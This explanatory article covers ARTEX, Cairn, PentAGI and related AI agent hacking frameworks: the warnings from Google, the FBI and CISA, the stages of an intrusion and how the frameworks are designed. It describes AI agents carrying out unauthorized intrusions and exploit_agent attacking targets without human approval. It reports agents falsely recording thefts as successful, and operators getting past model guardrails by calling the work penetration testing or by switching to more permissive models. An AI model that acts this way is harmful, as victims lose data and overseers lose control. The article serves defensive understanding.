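# The Mandiant and Google warning about ARTEX and other AI agent hacking frameworks

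## Penetration testing by AI agents, and how ARTEX appeared

ARTEX is an open-source program that directs AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems with little human input. A developer who writes in Chinese under the name Autumn-27 published it on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in July 2026 and offered it for authorized security testing. Intruders were using it by August. On October 30, two Google security teams, Mandiant and the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), published *ARTEX and Friends* (2026). The paper warned of "machine-speed" intrusions, whose steps follow one another faster than human defenders can assess them, and advised defenders on what to fix.

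Such software is called an agentic offensive framework, or framework for short, and ARTEX is the best-known example. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, also lists Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI. CISA and the FBI write that these frameworks run on "super intelligence" (SI), their term for the language models usually called AI. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) traces the wording to a Trump administration executive order.

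### Penetration tests and dual use

A penetration test is an authorized attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. The owner and the testers first agree on a scope, which sets which systems the testers may touch and how far they may go once inside. The testers then act as an intruder would and report how they got in. This method finds problems that a checklist misses. For example, a forgotten test account and a server that reveals too much in its error messages may each matter little alone, but together they can give an intruder access to the customer database.

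Skilled testers are expensive, so organizations tend to commission tests at intervals, and their systems change in between. Software that tested systems continuously would close that gap. TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026) notes that security teams run such platforms to probe their own defenses before attackers do. Even the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public warning about intruders who use such frameworks, recommends automated testing to defenders, on the grounds that periodic tests measure resilience only against attacks at a human pace.

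Breaking in with permission is technically the same act as breaking in without it. The difference is a contract, and the software works the same with or without one. Intruders exploit this, and the FBI warns that their traffic may include words such as "authorized" in the field where a program identifies itself to a server. The same ambiguity affects the language models. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), the models most common on attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX show no observable guardrails when the user presents the work as penetration testing.

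Tools that serve both sides in this way are called "dual-use", and they were a problem before AI. Criminals have for years run pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for penetration testers. A maker can do little about such abuse once a tool is released. The security company ThreatBook discontinued CyberStrikeAI after attackers abused it, but The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI After Hackers Use It* (2026) reports that forks, independent copies that others can change and republish, remain accessible.

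### The stages of an intrusion

Most intrusions pass through roughly the same stages, whether a person or a program carries them out. The FBI's alert on ARTEX sorts the activity investigators have observed into similar stages, so it can provide examples. A manufacturer with a public website, a supplier portal and a few hundred office computers can serve as a hypothetical target.

The intruder starts with reconnaissance: they list the manufacturer's internet-facing machines, identify the software each one runs and look for pages that nobody meant to publish. The FBI's examples include more than 500 requests that guessed at the names of web directories.

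Initial access is the first unauthorized entry. The intruder may use an already stolen password or find a flaw that lets in anyone who sends the right request. The hardest flaw to defend against is a zero-day, which attackers exploit before the software's maker has a fix available. Zero-days are rare, and much of the FBI's list of entry routes doesn't require one. The list includes weak administrator passwords, interfaces that don't require a login, and passwords left in the code that a website sends to every visitor's browser. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike said in ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) that the frameworks have not come up with new types of vulnerability. But a flaw of a familiar type can still be unknown to the people who run the program that contains it.

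Once inside, the intruder wants a foothold, which is a way to come back. One example is a web shell, a small program on the manufacturer's web server that runs any command the intruder sends. The intruder sends these commands through command and control (C2), the software and servers used to direct compromised machines. Some footholds involve no malicious program. The FBI also lists cases in which the intruder added new credentials to an application the victim already trusted.

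The supplier portal probably runs under an account with few rights. Privilege escalation means moving from that account to one with many rights, ideally an administrator's. Poor maintenance often makes this easier. In one of the FBI's examples, the intruder forged an administrator's digital pass using authentication keys that the owner had never replaced.

In lateral movement, the intruder goes from the first compromised system to others in the same network, here from the web server to the office computers and file stores. This usually requires a second round of reconnaissance, from inside the network. The FBI describes one inventory of more than 110,000 entries in a directory of users and machines, and another of the Windows computers that lacked CrowdStrike's protective software. It also reports that endpoint protection, which monitors individual machines, blocked several attempts to reach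 domain controllers, the servers that control who can log in to what.

Data theft, or exfiltration, comes last: the intruder gathers the files worth having and copies them out.

A defender who notices the intruder at any of these stages can still prevent the later ones, so the time between stages matters a great deal. ARTEX is noisy, and the FBI says its traffic may well trigger alerts, but defenders then have little time to coordinate a response. Some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours, not including lateral movement or theft. *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026) overstates this, reporting that the FBI said ARTEX can complete an entire hack in a few hours.

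### Scanners, chatbots and agents

Penetration testers have long automated parts of reconnaissance. A vulnerability scanner quickly sends each machine a fixed set of test requests, compares the responses with a catalogue of known flaws and lists the matches. A person then decides what to do with the list. If the supplier portal rejects a request because one field is missing, a simple scanner records a negative result and moves on to the next check.

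A chatbot can give that person advice. If the hacker pastes in the portal's error message, the model may identify the missing field and suggest a corrected request. The hacker still has to send the request, copy the portal's response back into the chat and ask again, so the work goes at the pace of someone typing.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, running a tool, reading the result and choosing again. If a request returns an error message, the agent can correct the request and resend it within seconds. If a web portal's reply contains a password, the agent can try that password on the mail server and look elsewhere if it fails. The tools are often ordinary security programs, such as scanners. One common way to connect them to the model is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets language models call outside tools.

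The framework is the software around the model. Meyers compared the model to a car's engine, and the framework to the body, chassis and wheels. According to Cox, ARTEX users connect a language model of their choice, and ARTEX creates agents that focus on different hacking tasks. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) describes how such frameworks generally work. The operator gives the framework a goal. The framework breaks the goal down into smaller tasks, uses its tools on the first and decides what to do next from the results. It can do this to many targets at the same time. In every campaign that investigators had documented by early December, a human still picked the targets and supervised the work.

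Defenders can find it hard to tell an AI agent from a scanner or a skilled human. The FBI lists three signs of an agent: faster decisions, rapid changes to failed requests, and the use of newly discovered credentials. No single sign is conclusive, since scanners are also fast and human intruders also use the passwords they find. But a person would struggle to do all three within seconds, and a scanner with fixed checks does not adapt.

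CISA says that frameworks add speed and scale but don't change the techniques intruders use or the vulnerabilities they target. That seems right for the individual steps, but speed and scale also change which targets are worth attacking. A human team with limited time will go for the manufacturer's main website and may never look at the supplier portal. Running an agent for extra hours costs little, so it can examine both. The FBI says that ARTEX excels at finding and exploiting peripheral systems like the portal, which get less security attention than flagship applications, and that it lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once.

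### Mandiant, GTIG and the security business

Mandiant, acquired in 2022, is Google's incident response business. Organizations call it in when they discover an intruder, and its investigators reconstruct how the intruder got in and what they did. GTIG tracks threat actors, the people or groups that carry out intrusions, often under names invented by security companies. It also follows how they use AI. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on September 8, covers the misuse of Google's Gemini models and other companies' tools. GTIG noted there that the more forward-leaning attackers were beginning to move from basic chatbot prompting to workflows run by agents. *ARTEX and Friends*, published seven weeks later, opens by returning to that observation.

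Mandiant also sells security services, and the web page that carries the warning advertises them, with a link for contacting its consultants. This is normal in the industry. CrowdStrike, whose expert explained ARTEX to ABC News, investigates intrusions and sells software that protects against them. The companies that investigate break-ins hold logs and disk images that nobody else has, and victims rarely publish their own, so an account of ARTEX has to rely on these companies. Their commercial interest is a reason to be careful with words like "unprecedented" and with general claims about how bad things are getting, but a weaker reason to doubt a specific finding, such as which account an intruder used and when. Their statements also don't always reflect that interest. CrowdStrike's Meyers, for example, told ABC News that "there's nothing new under the sun here".

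The government alerts are less independent of these companies than they look. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) points out that most of the case detail in the FBI's November alert comes from companies, and that the three-hour figure is Microsoft's. Microsoft and the FBI both giving that figure therefore counts as only one observation.

### From release to the FBI's alerts

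The main dates, all in 2026, are these:

- July 26: Autumn-27 publishes ARTEX on GitHub.
- August: the earliest malicious use of ARTEX that the FBI reports.
- October 8: Autumn-27 withdraws the code.
- October 30: the date on the Mandiant and GTIG report.
- November 13: the FBI issues an alert on ARTEX.
- November 30: CISA issues its alert on frameworks as a class.
- December 5: the FBI issues a second warning, which calls ARTEX "one example of a broader shift".

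Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, puts the release of ARTEX in August, while the FBI says July. The exact day comes from Censys, a company that scans the internet, as reported by YAC News. A July release is better supported, and it means that intruders began using the tool at most about five weeks later. The December warning dates the campaigns it describes to "at least October", but it covers frameworks in general and refers readers back to the November alert, so August remains the FBI's date for the first misuse of ARTEX.

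Little about the release suggests a criminal project. The same GitHub account publishes ScopeSentry, a program that inventories an organization's internet-facing systems, which had already drawn more than 2,000 stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks. ARTEX collected an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 in its first ten weeks. Autumn-27 denied any association with the attacks in the withdrawal statement, which Cox quotes in English, and called malicious use "entirely counter to my original intent". An author's statement made after the attacks is weak evidence of intent, though it fits the account's earlier work.

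The name invites a mix-up with ARTEMIS, a research agent that Stanford University researchers released in December 2025. The two are unrelated.

Autumn-27 had published ARTEX under the AGPL-3.0, an open-source license that lets anyone copy, change and republish the code as long as they share their changes on the same terms. Withdrawing the original did not affect copies people had already made. The original had been off GitHub for three weeks when Mandiant and GTIG published their warning.

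## What Mandiant and Google reported from their investigations

*ARTEX and Friends*, Google's October 30 warning, opens with recent cases in which threat actors used agentic frameworks against real networks and carried out "highly-automated intrusions". The eight-author paper is meant as remediation guidance, so the cases serve mainly as the reason for its advice. GTIG reports from September 8 and November 16 describe what Google found shortly before and after the warning.

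### Frameworks in live intrusions

Google called the same tools "agentic offensive frameworks" in the title of the October paper and "agentic pentesting frameworks" in the summary. In November Google described the frameworks as "autonomous" and "multi-agent", meaning that several agents divide the work among themselves.

GTIG and Mandiant named ARTEX, Cairn, CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI as examples, according to *Google Threat Intelligence Group Finds Multiple Cyber Attacks Using Pentesting AI* (Reed, 2026). *Google Threat Intelligence Group flags 4 agentic threat tools* (Shaw, 2026) lists the same four but mistakenly attributes the warning to the FBI.

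"Highly automated" is a weaker claim than "autonomous", and it fits the press accounts better. Reed writes that multiple threat actors abuse the frameworks to automate phases of an attack. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) describes attackers who automate specific operations during live attacks. Both descriptions are consistent with a person running the intrusion and using the software for some of its stages.

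The most specific observations come from coverage of the November report and concern Cairn and PentAGI. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Google saw Cairn in intrusion activity against organizations, including some in the US aerospace sector. Someone also used a separate tool, based on PentAGI, to scan organizations across Asia for weaknesses. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) combines the two observations in a way that could lead a reader to conclude that both tools were used in an attack on an American aerospace organization.

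Matthews separates scanning from intrusion, reporting that Google tied Cairn to intrusion activity and the PentAGI derivative only to the search for a way in. Scanning is reconnaissance, and an organization can be scanned every day without anyone getting in. Neither Matthews nor Otto says when the activity happened, who was behind it or whether the aerospace target lost anything. The phrase "based on PentAGI" suggests that someone had adapted the original, which is easy to do with open-source code.

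Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at GTIG, told Information Age that agents now explore several attack paths, troubleshoot errors and achieve objectives "in seconds and minutes". An objective here could be a single step, such as finding a password that works, rather than a whole intrusion. The recorded intrusions took hours, under three for the ARTEX intrusions that Microsoft timed and under six for the main case in GTIG's September report.

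### The six-hour credential theft

That case dates from the second quarter of 2026, according to CyberInsider, so it predates Autumn-27's release of ARTEX in late July. A financially motivated attacker compromised an organization's cloud infrastructure, the rented computers and storage that ran its systems. The attacker then combined an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of predefined agent instructions, which agents used to plan, build and run a large-scale campaign to collect login credentials.

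The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that the campaign compromised thousands of third-party credentials, meaning ones that belonged to someone other than the owner of the cloud account. The first victim's cloud account was therefore also a base for attacks on others.

The attacker made a rough framework from a coding chatbot, a prompt and agent instructions, none of which is unusual. Coding chatbots are designed to write programs, run them and correct them when they fail. The prompt gives the chatbot a goal, and the agent instructions, written in advance, tell each agent what its job is and how to do it. An attacker who can combine these does not depend on ARTEX or any other published tool, so removing such tools from GitHub would not have prevented this theft.

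Accounts of the case differ on who made the first break-in. CyberInsider reports that the attacker broke in and then used the agents. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* says the attackers also used agents to compromise the cloud resource. The September report makes CyberInsider's version more likely. According to SiliconANGLE, GTIG said in the report that it had not observed fully autonomous attack pipelines deployed against targets in the wild. GTIG probably would not have written that if agents had carried out this whole operation, from the first break-in to the password theft.

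The six hours cover planning and building as well as the theft itself. Much of the time saved was probably in building, since a human would have had to write and debug the collection software first. But the agent instructions were predefined, so the six hours may not include any time the attacker spent writing and testing them. The figure also isn't comparable to the three hours for ARTEX, because it covers a campaign against many outside accounts, while the ARTEX figure covers gaining high privileges inside a single victim.

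The September report also described an espionage group with alleged links to China that used Gemini, Google's model, to try to build an automated penetration testing framework. The framework was meant to carry out early intrusion work by itself, including port scanning, which checks which services on a machine accept connections. According to SiliconANGLE, the attempt failed and Google cut off the assets involved. Google could see the attempt because the group used Gemini, and would see much less of a group that did the same work with a model running on its own computers.

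### Exploits written from patches

The main finding of the November 16 report is a system that GTIG named exploit_agent. Researchers found it on a server its operator had left exposed to the internet. It automates working out what flaw a security update fixed, a technique much older than language models.

An update, or patch, is a change to a program's code, and for much web software anyone can read both the old version and the new one. Suppose the manufacturer's supplier portal runs on such software, and the new version adds a check on who may open an invoice. The change suggests that the old version let the wrong people open invoices. Portals whose owners haven't installed the patch still have that flaw. In security, a flaw that already has a patch is called an n-day, as opposed to a zero-day.

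Otto describes how exploit_agent turns this into a continuous process. The system links several agents, some using leading commercial models and others using models on the operator's own machines. When a patch for widely used web software appears, the agents compare the code before and after it to infer which flaw it fixes. The system then drafts an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) and runs it against targets without waiting for a person to approve the attack.

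Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, explained to Information Age why this is a problem for defenders. A patch becomes public on release but protects only those who have installed it. Organizations often take days or weeks to install one because they want to test it first or cannot take a system offline. That delay was tolerable partly because attackers also needed time to study the patch, so it becomes more dangerous if software studies the patch for them.

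Investigators found the framework on the server, along with data stolen from victims and scripts for reconnaissance inside a network, guessing passwords and installing web shells. One script deleted rival attackers' web shells. The victim data suggested that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Matthews notes that Google did not disclose how many organizations the operator had successfully attacked with the system.

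In the sentence Otto quotes, Google says that threat actors used AI tools to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation", with no human involved. That covers an intrusion only up to initial access, and leaves out the choice of targets, movement through the victim's network and data theft. Otto's opening sentence is broader. It says Google announced what its analysts believe to be the first cyberattack that AI ran from end to end, with no human at any stage. Scripts for the later stages were on the server, but their presence does not show whether an agent or a person started them.

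There are also signs that a person was involved at the start. A configuration file on the server contained an instruction to enter API keys for "auto-exploitation" there and not in a chat. API keys are passwords that give a program access to a paid service, in this case presumably the commercial models, and somebody had to supply them. The concentration on French websites suggests that somebody had also decided what kind of site to attack.

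Vanderlee called the case the first example "that we identified" of a threat actor using language models to automate finding a vulnerability, writing the exploit and using it to gain unauthorized access. Other actors may have done this earlier without leaving a server open. The stolen data shows that the operator had real victims, but Matthews, Otto and Information Age do not connect any particular theft with an exploit that the system wrote. The operator also had tools for guessing passwords and may have stolen some of the data that way.

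The only evidence of the operator's identity is comments in Russian in the code and the configuration file, and Google named no group or state. The comments show only that whoever wrote them used Russian, and because people copy and modify software, that person may not have run the attacks. Information Age reports that a Russian speaker may have developed the framework, operated it, or both. Otto's headline is more definite, attributing the attack to Russian-speaking hackers.

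#### How well the tools worked

Google also reported that autonomous tools often left recognizable traces that security teams could detect, and that some AI-written exploits did not work. For example, after two vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of websites, were patched on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. According to Otto, most of them did not work and were probably AI-generated.

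A high failure rate suggests that an exploit's existence is poor evidence that anyone can use it, and that defenders who count published exploits will overestimate the danger. But failures matter less to a framework's operator than to a human who takes a day over each attempt, because the framework can try an exploit, see it fail and write another with little effort. How soon the first working exploit arrives matters more to the victim than how many fail.

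In the November report, Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August, compared with 11 a month earlier in 2026 and an average of eight a month in 2025. AI that finds flaws faster is an obvious possible cause, but the August figure covers only one month and includes only exploitation that someone noticed. It also doesn't measure the activity that exploit_agent automates, which starts from flaws that already have a patch. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, told Matthews that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", with much greater speed and scale.

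#### Stolen access to models

Some criminals avoid paying to run agents around the clock by using other people's accounts. The November report described intruders who broke into companies' cloud accounts and used them to run AI systems. Some victims faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and in the most serious cases the total reached $1 million. Reed adds that other criminals resell access to high-performance models through underground proxy services, which pass a customer's requests to the model under someone else's account.

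Google does not appear to have linked exploit_agent to such theft. Still, the practice weakens two obstacles to using frameworks, the bill for the model and the provider's ability to identify the customer. Closing an abusive account helps less when the account belongs to an innocent company.

### What changed between the reports

GTIG's series shows a rough progression from chatbots in the spring to autonomous attacks in the autumn, but intruders were already using agent tools against real companies months before ARTEX existed. GTIG's May report described an actor linked to China who attacked a Japanese technology firm with HexStrike and Strix, two tools for running agents through multi-stage tasks. Hackread's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Develop a Zero-Day Exploit* adds that the actor combined them with Graphiti, a memory system. According to SiliconANGLE, GTIG's May report also confirmed,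 for the first time, that criminals had built a working zero-day exploit with AI.

The new development in October was that several actors had adopted ready-made frameworks. The attacker in the six-hour case had to assemble the agents, and the espionage group that tried to design a framework with Gemini failed. By the time of *ARTEX and Friends*, an intruder could download a finished one. This lowers the skill required. It also gives defenders shared code to study, because separate intruders who run the same code may leave similar traces.

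In the six-hour case, agents built the software for collecting credentials. With exploit_agent, reported in November, they also found the flaw, wrote the exploit and launched it. This is a real change from September, when GTIG said it had seen no fully autonomous pipeline in use. But the change is smaller than the two statements suggest, because November's "first" concerned discovery and exploitation rather than a whole attack pipeline.

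Investigations take time, so each Google report also describes what attackers could do some weeks or months earlier. The September report described an intrusion from the second quarter. In November, Google highlighted an August campaign against customers of PaperCut, an Australian maker of print management software, in which attackers used language models to test known vulnerabilities and compile lists of targets. That campaign took place before the September report came out, so part of the apparent jump in attackers' abilities between September and November may reflect an increase in what Google had found.

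Aurora Blum and David Mainor co-wrote both the October and November reports, so the reports support each other less than two from separate companies would. Google said with the November report that "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived". This is best read as the company's interpretation of a few cases, of which exploit_agent is the clearest.

### What incident response can and cannot establish

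Google based its May report on Mandiant's incident response work, on Gemini and on GTIG's own research, and CyberInsider lists similar sources for September. Abuse of Gemini shows what people asked for, including plans that came to nothing. An exposed server such as the one with exploit_agent shows the attacker's tools and some of what they stole, but little of what happened inside the victims' networks. Incident response starts with the victim instead.

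Mandiant has very good evidence about the intrusions it investigates. Investigators can often use the logs and disks of the affected machines to establish which accounts the intruder used and how many minutes passed between steps. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of Mandiant's investigations in 2025. When such a team reports that an intruder used a framework in a given network, it is sensible to believe the report by default.

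Even so, it can be hard to tell from a victim's logs that an agent was at work. A log records that an account opened a file at a certain second, but not who or what decided to open it. The evidence is strongest when the intruder leaves parts of the system behind, such as a prompt, agent instructions or the framework's files. Without those, investigators have only signs such as the pace of the activity, none of which is conclusive alone.

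Investigations also cannot show how common such cases are. Mandiant's clients are organizations that have noticed an intruder and can pay for help, so an attack that fails at the login page does not become a case. If most attempts with frameworks fail there, Mandiant's caseload will make the tools look more effective than they are. The caseload also leaves out intrusions that victims never notice, which creates a bias in the other direction. Frameworks are noisy, so their users are easier to notice than a patient human intruder and may account for a larger share of investigations than of intrusions. It is not clear which of these effects is larger.

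Reed and Shaw both point out that the November report does not give the number of intrusions or affected organizations behind Google's judgment. "Multiple threat actors" could mean three or thirty. A count would help a little, but readers would also need the total number of recent investigations, because thirty cases would be an upheaval out of a hundred but not out of several thousand. The closest thing to a baseline is *M-Trends 2026*, in which Mandiant did not consider 2025 to be the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. The same investigators sounded much more alarmed by October 2026. Their change in tone is informative because they were comparing new cases with many old ones, but it is still an expert impression rather than a rate.

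The hardest question is how the same intruder would have fared without AI. If attackers mostly exploit known flaws that nobody has fixed, as Hultquist says, then a competent human could have broken into many of the same networks, perhaps a few days later. Those days would have given some victims enough time to install the patch, but where a flaw had been left open for a year, the framework may only have made the break-in happen sooner. It may also have enabled attacks by people who could not otherwise have managed them, or on targets that no human would have bothered with. Investigators see each intrusion only once, with the tools the intruder happened to use. To separate the AI's contribution from that of the intruder and the unpatched server, they would need to compare attacks on the same network in which only the attacker's tools differ.

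## How the frameworks work

*Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, an article by the security consultancy TrustedSec, divides an AI-driven test or attack into three parts. The model supplies reasoning and proposes actions. The framework supplies the tools, runs them, and manages records and permissions. The deployment, a particular installation aimed at a particular target, supplies the access. Changing any of these can change the outcome, so an intruder's use of ARTEX indicates little about how capable that run was.

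### The planner and the workers

*ARTEX and beyond* (2026), an advisory from Cisco's threat research group Talos, describes the design of ARTEX. The operator gives the framework a target and an objective. A planner agent breaks the objective into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with security tools. The framework records assets, findings and progress in a shared graph. It needs relatively little input from the operator after a task begins.

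Suppose the manufacturer from the earlier example hires testers to find out whether one supplier could read another's invoices. The planner might start with three tasks: identify the software behind the supplier portal, list its pages, and check how it controls who can open what. A worker takes the first task, runs a scanner and records the result. If the scan finds an old login page that nobody knew about when the testing began, the planner can add a task to examine it.

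TrustedSec's list of commonly used tools includes programs that find a company's web addresses, identify the services running on them, check for known flaws and guess the names of unlisted pages. Cisco Talos says such frameworks also use outside services, including search engines that find machines exposed to the internet, stores of leaked passwords, services that solve CAPTCHAs, and proxies that route traffic through home internet connections. Some abilities that appear to come from the AI therefore come from rented services that any intruder could have used.

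Defenders build systems with the same division of labor. Rapid7, a security company, made one for authorized tests. Its orchestrator, the equivalent of ARTEX's planner, assesses the state of the engagement, decides what to do next, passes the work to a specialist agent and processes the result, but does no testing itself. The specialists handle enumeration (listing systems and accounts), code review, tests of running software, and reporting. One reason to separate the roles is that an agent working on an error it can't easily fix fills its working memory with details of that error and may lose track of the overall plan, while a separate planner avoids this because it never sees those details.

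ARTEX operators are often much less involved than people at Rapid7, which keeps them involved "at every point that matters". *Inside ARTEX* (2026), a study by the security company Check Point based on a view from inside attackers' consoles, found that operators could set an initial objective and leave the agents to pursue it. *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (Gibson, 2026), a news account of the study, reports that the operators' later messages were mostly progress checks, questions about whether the agents had compromised a target, and occasional changes of priority. The amount of supervision therefore depends on the operator as well as the framework's design.

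ARTEX runs on the operator's own server. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) points out that there is therefore no ARTEX program to find on a victim's machine, and that the same is true of PentAGI, CyberStrikeAI and Cairn. The victim receives requests, sign-in attempts and commands, and perhaps other malicious programs that the agents install once inside.

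### What the shared graph is for

A graph here is a set of points joined by links. One point might represent the supplier portal and another a user account, with a link showing that the account can log in to the portal. The graph keeps everything known about the portal together, regardless of which worker found it or when, whereas an ordinary log lists events in the order they happened.

The graph's first use is as memory. A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at one time, called its context, and long operations produce far more than that. In one cryptocurrency campaign in the Check Point study, agents generated 400,791 messages while pursuing 292 objectives, or nearly 1,400 messages per objective. At an assumed 200 words per message, that is about 80 million words. An agent that relied on its context alone would have to discard or summarize most of this, starting with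 details that looked unimportant, such as an account name in an error message. The graph keeps that name available to a worker that starts a related task two days later. Resecurity's *When AI Becomes the Attacker*, a security vendor's general description of these platforms, also explains that shared memory lets later tasks build on earlier discoveries.

The graph also lets agents work in parallel without exchanging messages directly. Ten workers that all messaged each other would need 45 connections, one for each pair. With the graph, each worker only has to read from and write to a shared record. The planner can see which tasks are open, and two workers are less likely to scan the same server.

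The third use is chaining, which means combining minor findings to break into a system. People do this too, but they have to remember earlier findings when they come across new ones. *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (The Hacker News, 2026) quotes Italy's national incident response team as saying that agents in campaigns the team had observed could "correlate even low-impact vulnerabilities in complex attack chains". The team was describing several tools together, including ARTEX and Cairn, so its statement doesn't establish that ARTEX's graph was responsible.

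*8분 만에 취약점 6개* (윤 and 박, 2026) describes a Korean demonstration in which someone entered the address of an online shop into an autonomous testing tool. A graph appeared that linked the site's entry points to possible flaws. After about eight minutes, the tool had identified six vulnerabilities and listed seven more that needed further checks.

The distinction between identified and possible flaws is important in a shared record because one worker's mistake can mislead all the others. If a worker wrongly records that a password works, the planner may spend the next hour assigning tasks that depend on it. In the cryptocurrency campaign, agents sometimes took a successful reply from a server as proof that they had stolen cryptocurrency, when it showed only that the server had accepted the request. The attacker earned nothing, although the agents had recorded 230 findings. TrustedSec adds that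 an agent can use up a lot of paid model time on a false positive, a flaw that isn't there. Repeated testing helps only if the model uses the responses to correct or reject its first idea.

### Why ARTEX has no model of its own

ARTEX relies on an outside model that the operator chooses. The options include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi, according to the FBI. The framework sends the model a description of the situation and the available tools, and the model returns text specifying the next action. ARTEX can use any model that does this reliably.

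ARTEX relies on someone else's model partly because of cost. A developer publishing code on GitHub can't afford to train a leading model, but connecting to an existing one takes only a few lines of configuration. This also keeps the framework from going out of date. Someone who downloaded ARTEX in July could connect it to a model released in November and perhaps get much better results from the same code. A weak model would make ARTEX look harmless, so a test result means little without the name of the model used.

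A model provider's refusal may only delay an attacker briefly. Check Point examined ten exposed ARTEX installations and saw safety guardrails trigger only with Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models, which were also the most common choice in the sample. Stopping the framework would require every provider with a sufficiently capable model to refuse, and even then operators could keep using models they run on their own hardware.

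The tools can also be replaced, because ARTEX supports the Model Context Protocol, which lets an operator add any compatible tool. This may explain why TrustedSec and Cisco Talos describe ARTEX differently. TrustedSec calls it a platform for penetration testing and "offensive command-and-control". Talos writes that it doesn't come with a traditional command-and-control (C2) framework but that operators can add one, which would account for the separate C2 programs Talos found on servers alongside ARTEX. The two descriptions are compatible if TrustedSec means control over the agents rather than over the victim's machines after a break-in, which, according to Talos, requires other software.

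### Cairn and state-space search

Cairn's developers describe it as a state-space search engine. State-space search is a general method for finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a desired one. The program needs a description of the current situation (the state), a list of the actions possible in that state, a way to learn what each action changes, and a test for whether it has reached the goal.

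For example, suppose someone stands in a hallway and wants a ledger from a locked archive. The state is the set of things the person is carrying, which is empty at the start. Only the kitchen and the reception are unlocked. The kitchen holds nothing useful, so searching it leaves the state unchanged. The reception holds the key to the office, and the office holds the key to the archive. The shortest solution is to search the reception, then the office, then the archive.

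A program that isn't given the layout can still find this solution if it keeps a list of rooms it could search but hasn't yet. It picks a room, searches it, updates the state, adds to the list any room a new key opens, and repeats until it has the ledger. At worst it wastes one action on the kitchen. Without the list, it might return to the kitchen after finding each new key.

In a penetration test, the state consists of what the testers know and which accounts and machines they can use. Finding a password can give them access to more. A real network offers many possible actions at each step. If there were ten at each of five steps, there would be 100,000 sequences, and an intruder who tried them all would be very slow and very conspicuous. A language model can help by judging which actions look promising. Older search programs need a programmer to write rules for this, but a model can read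 an unfamiliar error message and make a reasonable guess.

Tracking states also takes less work than tracking sequences. An agent could make ten independent findings in more than 3.6 million orders, but all of them lead to the same state, in which the agent knows all ten things. As long as no action destroys an earlier finding, the agent never has to go back and try another order.

That condition often fails in a defended network. Too many wrong passwords can lock an account, and a defender can change a stolen password or cut off a compromised machine. Part of the recorded state is then false, and an agent that doesn't check will keep planning with credentials that no longer work. Changing credentials during an intrusion therefore blocks one route of access and can also invalidate plans that the agents have built on the old credentials.

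Cairn and ARTEX are separate Chinese-developed tools, but YAC News reports that ARTEX's documentation cited Cairn as a design reference. Wilson (2026), in *Solo Pod*, a podcast about running ARTEX, also discusses what it borrows from Cairn. The resemblance is easy to see in general terms. ARTEX's graph holds much of what would be the state in a search program, and its planner chooses what to try next, so "planning" and "search" are two ways of looking at the same activity. Planning works backward from an objective, such as reading another supplier's invoices, to the steps it requires, while search works forward from what is already possible. An agent that knows very little about a network has to do a good deal of searching before planning is useful.

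Cairn is unrelated to CAIRN, a toolkit that Cisco Talos released to help researchers hunt for and classify malware that uses AI (Fetterman, 2026). A defender who sees the name in a report needs to check which one it refers to.

### PentAGI and CyberStrikeAI

PentAGI has a web console through which a person can monitor the agents. Cisco Talos says it displays a full graph of the attack chain, the sequence of steps from first contact with a target to the goal. Talos describes this graph as part of the interface for designing and following an attack, while it describes ARTEX's shared graph as the place where the framework records assets, findings and progress as the agents work. These descriptions do not rule out either graph doing both jobs.

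For a legitimate tester, a clear view of the chain may be the most valuable part. The manufacturer's managers are unlikely to act on a list of 40 minor flaws, but they may act on a picture showing how four of them lead to the customer database. The picture also helps them choose a repair, because fixing one flaw can break the whole chain. An intruder can use the same picture to decide which half-finished attack to focus on.

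CyberStrikeAI's developers put more emphasis on supervision. They describe it as a platform that "connects planning, execution, human oversight, evidence, and replay in one auditable workspace". Planning and execution correspond roughly to the work of ARTEX's planner and workers. Human oversight means a person can follow and direct the work. Evidence is the saved output that supports a finding, and replay presumably lets a tester go back through the recorded steps. These features are sensible for a company selling penetration tests, because its customers will want proof that a flaw is real and a repeat test after they fix it.

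None of these features prevents misuse. An intruder can ignore the oversight functions or use them to supervise an attack, and can use the stored evidence to recall how they got in. Attackers used CyberStrikeAI despite a warning on its GitHub page to use it only on systems the user owns or has permission to test.

Other tools divide the work differently. HexStrike AI plugs into other AI programs, including coding assistants, through MCP. Hephaestus doesn't need a web console because its operator can control it through Telegram. A defender who could recognize only ARTEX's console would miss both, even though the scans and sign-in attempts reaching the network might look similar.

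### A worked example

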